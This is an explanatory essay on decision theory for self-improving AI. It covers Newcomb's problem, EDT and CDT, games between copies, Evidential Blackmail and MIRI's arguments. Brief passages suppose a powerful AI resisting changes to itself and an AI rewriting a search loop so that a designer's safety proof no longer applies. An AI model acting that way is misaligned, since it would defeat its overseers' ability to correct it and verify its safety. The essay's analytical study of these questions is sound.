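# Why decision theory matters for designing seed AI and artificial general intelligence

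## What are seed AI, decision theory and an agent that models its own code?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose among the actions open to it. Its usual examples involve people. Since about 2009, a small group of researchers has asked what the theory would have to look like for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They are especially interested in seed AI, an initial AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly until it is far more capable than at the start. Some of them argue that nobody should build such a system without a better formal account of what a good decision is. Their argument draws on two literatures that developed separately, one on self-improving machines and the other on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or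 two.

### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

The idea of self-improving machines is as old as the field of AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

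That last step requires a further assumption, that the difficulty of the next improvement doesn't grow faster than the machine's intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects objections of this sort (diminishing returns, physical limits on intelligence, the difficulty of defining a "rate" of intelligence growth) along with replies, and reports little consensus. Most of the questions about decision theory remain either way, because they arise once a system can revise how it makes decisions, even if it does so slowly.

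Good's machine starts out above the human level and builds other machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed both features. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it runs out of hardware or can quickly build new infrastructure, by which he meant nanotechnology.

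Two years later this had become his default forecast. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent, and advised designers to plan for the awkward case: changes of architecture come fast, the AI directs them itself, no human has a say while they happen, and the process may start in a system that doesn't yet have general intelligence. So a seed AI need not begin as an AGI, and an AGI need never touch its own code. The worry about decision theory is sharpest where the two meet, in a capable agent that is also its own engineer. (The picture of a program editing its own source also predates modern machine learning, and how far it fits systems made by training is a separate question.)

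### What a decision theory computes

A utility is a number that stands for how much an agent prefers an outcome. It needn't be money or pleasure; a utility function is just a way of writing preferences down so that one can do arithmetic with them. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, it weighs each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

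EU(a) = Σ P(o, if I did a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of a mistake that decision theory helps avoid. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He treats the result as settled, but studying makes passing more likely. With invented numbers, if passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the chance of passing is 90% with study and 50% without, then studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 for not studying.

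An agent can score whole plans in the same way. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "study if the practice test goes badly, otherwise sleep". In the exam example, it makes no practical difference whether the agent ranks actions or policies.

Decision theorists mostly agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about how it should work out the consequences of each action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the rival theories as giving different recipes for the counterfactual, the situation the agent imagines when it asks what would happen if it took a given action.

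Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes it has learned that it takes action a, updates all its beliefs on that news, and sees how good the world then looks. It picks the action with the highest

E[U | a],

the expected utility given a. In plain words, it does whatever it would be happiest to hear that it had done.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses

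E[U | do(a)].

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate do(a), the agent sets its action to a, removes the arrows that lead into the action, and recalculates the probabilities of the action's effects. Everything else keeps the probability it had before. A CDT agent picks the action with the highest expected utility calculated this way.

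An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how conditioning differs from the do operation. An agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you heard that a rational agent had taken the $1, you'd suspect she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. Conditioning on her choice raises the estimated value of taking the $1 because it makes such a reason more likely. Under the do operation, her choice isn't evidence of a reason, so taking the $1 leaves her $99 poorer than taking the $100.

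The two theories agree in most everyday decisions. When an action correlates with an outcome only because it causes it, as studying does with passing an exam, E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] are equal. The theories can disagree only when something the agent cares about is correlated with its choice but not caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the agent, put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take box B alone, and left. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

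| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent whose utility equals dollars calculates the expected payoff conditional on each choice. Given that it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the million is there with probability only 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent takes one box because that choice has the higher expected payoff.

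A CDT agent treats the prediction as independent of its choice, because nothing it does now can cause a past event. If it assigns probability p to box B being full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

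*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates the causal argument for taking both boxes by supposing that box B has no back. A friend standing behind it can see what is inside but can't signal to you. Whether the box is full or empty, she knows you would be $1,000 richer if you took both. Evidential theorists point out that the people who take only box B end up with the million. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, that it could be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand even though one-boxing itself is irrational at the time of the choice.

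Philosophers haven't settled Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two, and 31% fell under "other". Another 714 people skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

Newcomb's problem doesn't require the near-magical predictor that puts many people off. If the predictor is right with probability q, an EDT agent prefers one box when q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which happens at any q above 0.5005. A predictor slightly more accurate than a coin flip is therefore enough, provided it is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. CDT's answer doesn't depend on q. Decision theorists call a problem "Newcomblike" when something other than the action's effects, such as a prediction or a copy, depends on how the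 agent decides.

### When the agent is a program

For people, Newcomblike problems are mostly thought experiments, though philosophers do debate medical cases and cases of two people who think very much alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, remarks that EDT-style reasoning has often been regarded as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to humans. A program's situation differs from a human chooser's in four ways.

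Anyone who has an AI agent's program file can copy it. Two copies of a deterministic program give the same output for the same input, so one copy's decision in effect settles the other's, without any communication between them. In practice, copies drift apart. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that people can branch and fine-tune AI agents as well as copy them, so an agent may have no unique future continuation. Other pairs of agents are neither exact duplicates nor strangers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* raises as an open question the case of two agents that gave the same answers on 95% of a long battery of tests. That figure is less informative than it looks, because two agents that each say yes to nearly everything will also agree 95% of the time, and this tells neither agent much about what the other would do if it said no itself.

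Other agents can read the program. *Open-source game theory* studies games between agents that can see each other's code, so a player's move may depend on the opponent's source. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) defines the outcome of such a game by giving each agent the other's source code as input. The simplest players ignore this input. CooperateBot always returns "cooperate", and DefectBot always returns "defect". Others search for a mathematical proof about what the opponent will do and act on what they find, which nobody can do with a human opponent.

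Someone who can't understand an agent's code can still run it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other before moving. Where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, this option creates equilibria that are better for both players. In some other games it leaves both worse off, so being predictable isn't always an advantage. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that an agent may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation if the simulated setting resembles its usual one.

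These three are partly matters of degree, since people also predict each other with some success. The last is harder for people to match, because a program with write access to its own code can replace the rule by which it chooses. People make resolutions and break them. To give humans the same power, Yudkowsky had to imagine a future species, evolved or engineered to be good at sticking to diets, that carries out its resolutions with no chance of second thoughts. A seed AI is designed to revise itself, so its options include becoming an agent that decides differently. Its decision theory therefore has to rank decision theories, including itself.

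To do that well, the agent needs a model of its own code. This need not lead to an infinite regress of models within models, because a program can contain and manipulate an accurate description of itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result in the theory of computation that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, shows how to build one. The description gives the code but not its output, so the agent can refer to its decision before making it. The difficulty is in evaluating the actions it won't take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic program that is part of a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, but the expected-utility formula also requires a value for each of the others, and therefore for worlds in which a fixed piece of code does something that it does not do.

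In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that has its own source code S and a string X holding all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output. The consequences of that choice include what happens in every program that calls S or something logically equivalent to it, wherever the program runs. This idea became updateless decision theory. Within a week, Yudkowsky (2009) replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a sketch of his own, closely related proposal. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, published his full paper in 2010. At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein made the connection to AI safety explicit in a report that presents decision theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. They argue that people who cannot formally state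 what the best decision is are probably not ready to build heuristics for finding it. The AGI-2015 conference accepted a shorter version of the report.

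## Why would the builders of AGI need a better decision theory?

Soares and Fallenstein warn about people who can't state what the best decision is, which is one reason to work on decision theory before AGI arrives. There are at least four others, and writers on the subject often shift from one to another. Besides Soares and Fallenstein, the main proponents of these arguments are Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communication at MIRI. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another. Some are arguments for a sound theory inside the machine, while others are only for a better understanding among the people who build it.

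| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Required before AGI, or useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (Soares and Fallenstein) | Tests can't cover every situation a very capable system will meet. Without a definition of a good decision, nobody can justify trusting the system in the rest. | Define the best decision formally, then design approximations to it. | Required for high confidence |
| Clarity (Bensinger, Soares) | The puzzles of decision theory mark gaps in what people understand about reasoning. Designers with those gaps can't predict or diagnose their own systems. | Close the gaps before making irreversible design choices. | Very useful |
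| No self-correction (Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein) | An agent judges a new decision theory by the one it already has. Some flawed theories favour flawed successors. | People must choose the starting theory well. | Required if the AI can rewrite itself freely |
| Exploitation (Dai's account of early thinking at MIRI) | Powerful agents will predict one another. Some decision rules give in to threats or fail to cooperate. | The AI needs a rule that holds up against such agents. | Required if the AI meets them before it can repair itself |
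| Safety margin (Yudkowsky) | An agent with a weaker theory is safe only within limits. Seeing the limits takes a grasp of the stronger theory. | Understand the stronger theory even when building the weaker agent. | Required of the designers, not of the AI |

### Saying what a good decision is

The specification argument starts from the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best scorers) to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an oscillator on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it produced a makeshift radio that used the tracks on the board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A smarter-than-human system may likewise meet conditions that its programmers did not test or imagine, and a bad decision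 at a critical moment could be catastrophic. The programmers therefore need a theoretical reason to expect the system's decision algorithm to make good decisions in untested conditions.

That in turn requires them to say what a good decision is. Soares and Fallenstein want a precisely defined process that takes a description of a world, an agent in it, and some preferences, and identifies the agent's best available action. Nobody could run such a process, but it would serve as a standard, much as perfect play does in chess. Perfect play is defined exactly by working backwards from every possible final position. No computer can finish that calculation, but programmers can use the definition to understand what a chess engine's shortcuts are meant to approximate.

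CDT and EDT don't yet supply this standard, even in problems without a predictor, so even a convinced two-boxer has to deal with the gap. CDT tells an agent to set its action and work out the effects, but a detailed enough description of a computer contains transistors and no single part that is the action. Suppose the hardware might overheat, and some choices take more computation than others. A model that treats the choice as a single node leaves out the facts about transistors that determine whether the machine fails. The agent's boundary is even harder to draw when a program runs across several machines.

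Bird and Layzell's radio is good evidence about testing, but it only weakly supports work on decision theory. Their algorithm rewarded oscillation and produced it. The problems were the scoring and the experimenters' assumptions about the room, and a better account of counterfactuals would have fixed neither. Someone could accept the whole lesson and work on better objectives instead of decision theory.

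It also seems possible to have a theoretical reason to trust an algorithm without a formal definition of the best decision in any environment. Railway engineers can prove that a signalling system never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track without defining the best timetable. Translation programs work well although nobody has formally defined the best translation. People can correct a bad translation, whereas a superintelligent system might make a mistake that nobody has the chance to correct. That difference seems important, but it means that much of the argument for a formal definition depends on the stakes. A definition also wouldn't be enough by itself. Programmers still write sorting programs with bugs, even though "the same items, in ascending order" specifies a sorted list completely.

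Soares and Fallenstein call this work "necessary" at the outset, but they conclude only that it is very difficult to justify high confidence in a practical heuristic without a formal description of a good decision. This claim is about what the builders can justify, and an AI might still decide well even if nobody could vouch for it.

They also consider what to do if the theory proves too hard or AGI comes first. The builders might have the AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted after more thought, rather than rely on its own judgement. This wouldn't require a finished theory, but the builders would have to trust the system with at least that one decision. If the builders used an approximation of CDT in the meantime, they would still have to specify where the agent's action is, which policies it can choose and what counts as an observation. This suggests that builders need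 a better understanding of decision theory than anyone had in 2014, but perhaps not a complete one.

### Working without a theory

The clarity argument rests on weaker assumptions and is harder to refute. Bensinger set it out on social media and reposted it in 2018. He regards the puzzles about counterfactuals, coordination and updatelessness as anomalies that point to gaps in the best current account of good reasoning. Updatelessness means choosing the policy that looks best from one's starting beliefs, before taking observations into account.

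Two programs can each respond sensibly to their beliefs and still coordinate badly. Suppose each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each believes that the other follows an odd strategy of cooperating 1% of the time with a player who follows the same strategy and always defecting against anyone else. Adopting the strategy then brings an average of 1.01, while refusing brings at most 1, so both adopt it and get about half of what they would have got by cooperating. A designer would like to prevent this without producing a program that others can exploit, but there is no agreed way to do so.

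Soares describes more exactly where decision theory comes in by treating the whole problem of AI as a search. A function f takes the AI's next action, encoded as a number, and returns how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an input that makes f large. It may know the definition of f but be unable to calculate its values, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has. A second difficulty is that "if the AI takes that action" can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different f.

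In Newcomb's problem, the same search procedure takes one box when it maximises the evidential function and both when it maximises the causal one. A more powerful search would only find each maximum faster. The two functions seldom lead to different choices in everyday decisions, so a designer who had chosen the wrong one might run many tests without noticing.

Bensinger concedes that a theory isn't strictly necessary. With enough trial and error, someone might build a probabilistic reasoner without understanding probability, much as evolution produced human beings. But such a builder would mostly be unable to tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict from a design how safe the system would be, or trace a fault to its root. He wants AGI developers to be able to aim at a narrow target and avoid the opaque, tangled designs that nobody would accept in secure software.

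How strongly the example of evolution counts against the need for a better decision theory depends on the consequences of failure. Natural selection worked through an immense number of organisms, and nearly every failure was local. Developers are in a somewhat similar position if they can make their mistakes on weak systems and learn from them, but trial and error offers them very little if their first serious mistake is irreversible.

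The comparison with probability theory is encouraging up to a point. People gambled and insured ships long before Pascal and Fermat worked out the mathematics of chance in 1654. The theory let their successors price bets that nobody had placed before and find errors in plausible arguments, which is the kind of help Bensinger hopes for. But the success of probability theory doesn't show that the puzzles of decision theory have an equally good solution, or that anyone will find it in time. Dai wrote in 2019 that he wasn't optimistic about solving decision theory definitively.

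Bensinger also compares designing AGI to designing rockets. Designing a rocket is very different from discovering the inverse-square law of gravity, but an engineer who understands gravity has a great advantage. This is true, although Chinese armies fired rockets centuries before Newton. Their rockets only had to travel a short distance, and they could fire many of them. A theory of gravity becomes indispensable when a rocket has to reach the Moon and there will be only a few launches. The comparison therefore suggests that theory matters more the further a system moves from familiar conditions and the harder it is to recover from failed attempts, but it can't settle whether AGI is more like the early rockets or the Moon launches.

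Astronomers had also tested Newtonian gravitation against the motions of the planets for more than two centuries before anyone aimed a rocket at the Moon. Designers have no comparable observations for checking whether an agent ought to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky objected to judging probability theory and Newtonian gravitation by the same standard, because only gravitation is an empirical hypothesis. Ngo replied that one must first know whether an abstraction is well defined. He thought functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, was well defined for Newcomb's problem and for exact duplicates but depended on vague intuitions everywhere else. If Ngo is right, a designer who relies on the theory outside those cases is still partly guessing.

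In the discussion of Bensinger's post, gsastry suggested that MIRI's intuition might come from another comparison, between an ideal reasoner and a Carnot engine. A Carnot engine is an imaginary heat engine with no friction or other losses, and no real engine working between the same temperatures can be more efficient. The comparison fits the clarity argument rather well, since nobody builds a Carnot engine but engineers use it to see how much a real engine could be improved. Still, steam engines had pumped water out of mines for about a century before Carnot published his analysis in 1824, and it is an open question whether reasoning has a single ideal of this kind.

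Competition between designs gives developers another reason to want a better decision theory, even if they could build AGI without one. If people don't understand how effective decision-making works, the designs they do understand will tend to lose out to designs that work better but that they don't understand. Trial and error might then produce AGI but leave its makers less able to align it. A better theory would help only if it led to designs that can compete.

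### Flaws that matter once the AI is running

Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't be relied on to correct its own decision theory after it is switched on, because decision theories have more than one stable end point. A CDT agent that rewrites itself becomes what he calls Son-of-CDT, the procedure that CDT would recommend installing, rather than an agent that follows a logical decision theory. He compares this with goals, which greater intelligence doesn't automatically improve either.

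The exploitation argument appeared early, in replies to *Naive Decision Theory*, a forum post by snarles from when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. Snarles asked why an AGI couldn't consider every program up to a certain length, predict how much utility each would have produced in, say, ten billion years, and turn itself into the best one. The user cousin_it replied that the predictions were the problem, because a badly chosen prediction can make itself true by influencing what the AI does. He imagined an alien AI, built a million years ago, that foresees humans building an AI of this design and commits itself to a ruinous war unless it receives 99% of their resources. The new AI works out that the alien exists and hands over the resources at once, but the alien made its commitment only because it could foresee that response. He also worried that copies of the AI in distant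 parts of the universe might fight when they could cooperate.

snarles thought it reasonable to assume a million years or two of breathing room before any such encounter, in which case the AI could grow first and work on decision theory later. cousin_it answered that many people on the forum expected to get only one try, because a powerful AI would resist changes, and that an AI whose code assumes it is alone would go on assuming so as the alien ships arrived. His answer borrows the premise that the AI won't correct itself. Without that premise, exploitation shows that a bad decision theory is expensive but gives no deadline for replacing it. An AI might of course meet dangerous rivals on Earth much sooner than it met any aliens, which would leave it less time to make the repair.

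Yudkowsky gave the safety-margin argument in a 2018 exchange with the AI researcher Michael Cohen, who saw no reason why an aligned CDT agent should fail. Yudkowsky granted that a first AGI might get by with CDT if it had a limited task, thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every domain and couldn't freely modify itself. But he thought its designers should understand the logical decision theories in order to know that it needs those restrictions. He compared two programmers who choose the sorting algorithm mergesort over quicksort. He would have far more trust in the one who understands quicksort but finds mergesort easier to debug than in the one who can't understand anything better than mergesort.

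This is a requirement on the designers, not on the AI's own decision theory. The comparison with sorting is a little generous to the argument, since programmers completely understand both sorting methods and nobody has a finished logical decision theory. Still, Yudkowsky could already list several restrictions in 2018, so even an incomplete theory evidently provides some margin. The argument doesn't specify how much margin is enough.

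### Why did MIRI work on decision theory?

People who were close to this work give different accounts of its purpose. Years later, Dai recalled a belief that researchers had to solve decision theory fully before anyone built AGI, because otherwise the AI might fail to cooperate with other AIs, give in to an acausal threat, or lose a commitment race. An acausal threat works through the victim's reasoning about the threatener, without any physical contact. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents in such a race have reason to bind themselves early, because others will give way to commitments they have learned about. As Dai remembered it, the early view was that researchers could put off the problem of human values but not decision theory.

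Bensinger, by contrast, denied in a 2018 post that MIRI was trying to make sure AGI systems would be "decision-theoretic". The following year, in the discussion of *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2019), he added that the main worry had never been that people would build CDT into an AI by mistake. He said researchers had learned from the odd recommendations of CDT and EDT that they misunderstood something basic about decisions. He didn't mind if good reasoning arose in an AGI without anyone designing it in, as long as the system ended up safe and its makers could still see the properties that mattered for alignment.

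Others point to stability under self-modification. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives the example of an AI containing a loop that searches through programs exactly 100 times. Its designer has proved that the search can't find a malicious program that takes over the system, but the proof assumes 100 repetitions. If more repetitions give better results, the AI has a reason to raise the number, and the proof no longer applies. An AI with optimal code would have no such reason, so the proof would still apply. The post suggests that people value decision theory because an AI with the best one wouldn't rewrite itself.

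The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. An AI with a perfect decision theory and a poor search loop would still have reason to change the loop. The post's argument holds only if all the code is optimal, and a seed AI starts with code that its designers expect it to improve. The post also mentions an exception, an environment in which an all-powerful agent punishes any AI that leaves its code alone. A commenter added that a bad theory might lead an AI to conclude, wrongly, that the theory was already the best, and so to keep it.

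The documents of the time support parts of each account. *Naive Decision Theory* shows that extortion and failed cooperation were familiar reasons on the forum for wanting a better decision theory, though cousin_it stressed that he had no connection with the institute. Soares and Fallenstein's MIRI report leads with specification and uses cases of blackmail to show that CDT and EDT can misidentify the best action. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with a grant-making organisation, Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the friendliness of AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to find people who could map all the theoretical problems along the way.

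That plan may explain much of the disagreement. If a group expects to design an AGI itself from explicit principles, the theory its researchers hold and the theory the machine uses are nearly the same, so the group has little need to ask which one the work is meant to improve. The question becomes pressing once someone else is likely to build the AGI by other methods. Bensinger's reason can still apply in that case, because other developers could also benefit from a clearer understanding. The reason Dai remembers depends more directly on how the finished system behaves, particularly on whether agents that follow the standard theories actually lose out to agents that can predict them.

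## How do the standard theories fail when others can predict the agent?

Soares and Fallenstein use three short problems to argue that agents following the standard theories lose out when others can predict them. CDT agents do badly in a game against their own copies, EDT agents pay a researcher for good news, and both give in to an extortionist who would have left a more stubborn agent alone.

### Playing against a copy

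Two identical deterministic programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each knows that the other is identical, neither can send a message, and each cares only about its own score.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 (copy gets 2) | 0 (copy gets 3) |
| Defect | 3 (copy gets 0) | 1 (copy gets 1) |

A CDT agent treats the copy's move as independent of its own, because neither move can cause the other. If it assigns probability p to the copy cooperating, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so the agent defects. The copy does the same calculation and also defects, so they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating. EDT agents cooperate here, because an agent's own cooperation is conclusive evidence that its copy cooperates too.

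Soares and Fallenstein object to how CDT evaluates the code that both copies will run, because the calculation relies on impossible outcomes in which one copy cooperates while the other defects. But they don't think cooperation is right in every version of the game. If programmers could change one program after the copying but before the game, CDT would correctly advise them to make it defect, since the change wouldn't affect the other program.

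The copy doesn't have to be perfect for cooperating to be the better choice. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability q, and the opposite move otherwise. Cooperating brings 2 when the moves match and 0 when they don't, an average of 2q. Defecting brings 1 when they match and 3 when they don't, an average of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating therefore has the higher average when q exceeds 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* considers an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, which gives averages of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At 90%, the averages are 1.8 and 1.2.

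The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, one for each player. The other player's cooperation takes the place of the million dollars, and the extra gain from defecting takes the place of the thousand. By his general rule, the two theories give different advice once the reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. The threshold is therefore higher when defecting is more tempting. For Newcomb's problem, it is 0.5005. In the game above, the copy's cooperation is worth 2 and defecting adds 1, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.75.

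Lewis used "reliability" to mean the average of the chance that the prediction is right if the agent cooperates and the chance that it is right if the agent defects. Someone who always predicts defection, in a population where 90% defect, is right 90% of the time but has a reliability of only 50%.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI could face a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. The averages of 1.8 and 1.2 apply to this case only if the programmers also intend to cooperate when they predict cooperation. Programmers who wanted the highest score could instead defect when they predicted cooperation, and get 3. Cooperation is therefore the better choice for a predictable agent only if the other party's action depends on the prediction in the right way, with cooperation following predicted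 cooperation and defection following predicted defection.

None of this persuades a committed causal theorist. Lewis would defect no matter how alike the players were or how sure he was that they would choose the same way, because his choice has no causal effect on the other player's.

### Evidential Blackmail

EDT agents cooperate with their copies because they treat their own actions as evidence. The same reasoning costs them a lot of money in a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail. A program has grown rich on the stock market. It has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours, and it estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An AI researcher with a reputation for honesty has the program's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly.

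The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher then sends the message in only two cases: when there is no scandal and the program will pay, and when there is a scandal and the program won't. The message explains this procedure and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which case applies.

Suppose the message arrives. If the program pays, that implies there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, that implies there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent prefers the smaller loss, so it pays. But paying cannot prevent a scandal that has already either happened or not, so a CDT agent refuses.

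The cost of paying is easier to see by comparing the two policies before the researcher gets in touch.

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | No message; loses $150 million | Message; pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | Message; loses $150 million | No message; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so the $99.6 million difference consists entirely of payments to the researcher. But among programs that receive the message, those that pay end up $50 million better off than those that refuse. Refusing looks better only when the comparison includes all the cases in which a refusing program receives no message. An EDT agent that anticipated the scheme would block the researcher's messages, but it would pay once it had read one.

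Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story as XOR Blackmail, where "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". In their version, the bad news is a termite infestation that would cost a homeowner $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because the predictor had nothing to do with the termites, so this isn't blackmail in the usual sense.

The researcher's accuracy matters much more here than the copy's accuracy did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the predictions are right only 90% of the time, whatever the program would do. A program that refuses to pay then gets the message because of a real scandal 0.36% of the time (0.4% × 90%) and because of a wrong prediction 9.96% of the time (99.6% × 10%). Refusing after getting the message is now evidence of only about a 3.5% chance of a scandal, which is too low for an EDT agent to pay $100 million.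 The researcher has to be right roughly 99.8% of the time to get the full sum. But a less accurate researcher can still profit by asking for less, since an EDT agent would pay up to about $5 million even at 90% accuracy.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists deny that EDT, properly applied, recommends choosing an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, even when it does nothing to cause that outcome. The standard defence comes from Ellery Eells, and it works best on cases with a hidden physical cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a case in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. If someone hands you a kitten, petting it is pleasant and harmless, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so EDT seems to advise against petting it.

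Eells's reply is that you can notice your own fondness for the kitten before you decide. If the parasite influences your choice only through that fondness, then once you know about it, petting the kitten tells you nothing more about your health:

P(parasite | fondness, petting) = P(parasite | fondness).

This feeling is called the "tickle". *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how Eells extended the idea to cases without any noticeable feeling. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational agent's action only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the hidden cause from its action. An AI that can inspect its own utility function seems ideally placed to use this defence.

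Self-knowledge doesn't help in Evidential Blackmail, according to Soares and Fallenstein, and their reason seems right. The scandal doesn't influence the program's desires or its beliefs about its options, so there is no hidden cause for the program to discover by knowing itself better. The correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending the message. Once the message has arrived, payment and a scandal can't occur together, however well the program knows itself. This is why Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the termite version against EDT instead of the usual medical example, which requires an agent unsure of its own desires.

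A defender of EDT could reply that a program with access to its code might work out what the researcher predicted, but this wouldn't help against a predictor who is never surprised, as the problem stipulates. If the program became certain that the researcher had expected payment, it could infer that there was no scandal, refuse, and save $100 million. But the researcher would have foreseen that refusal, and the message would then mean that there was a scandal. The reply might succeed if a last-minute change of mind could surprise the researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider ratification, a rule that permits only actions that still look best to an agent that expects to take them. Ratification doesn't help either, because an EDT agent that expects to pay still prefers paying.

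Even where the tickle defence works, an EDT agent that knows itself well enough to pet the kitten will, by the same reasoning, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and lose the million that made EDT attractive. Huttegger, who tries to repair the defence, claims only to partly reconcile EDT and CDT. On his account, the two still differ when an agent expects not to be fully effective in its choices.

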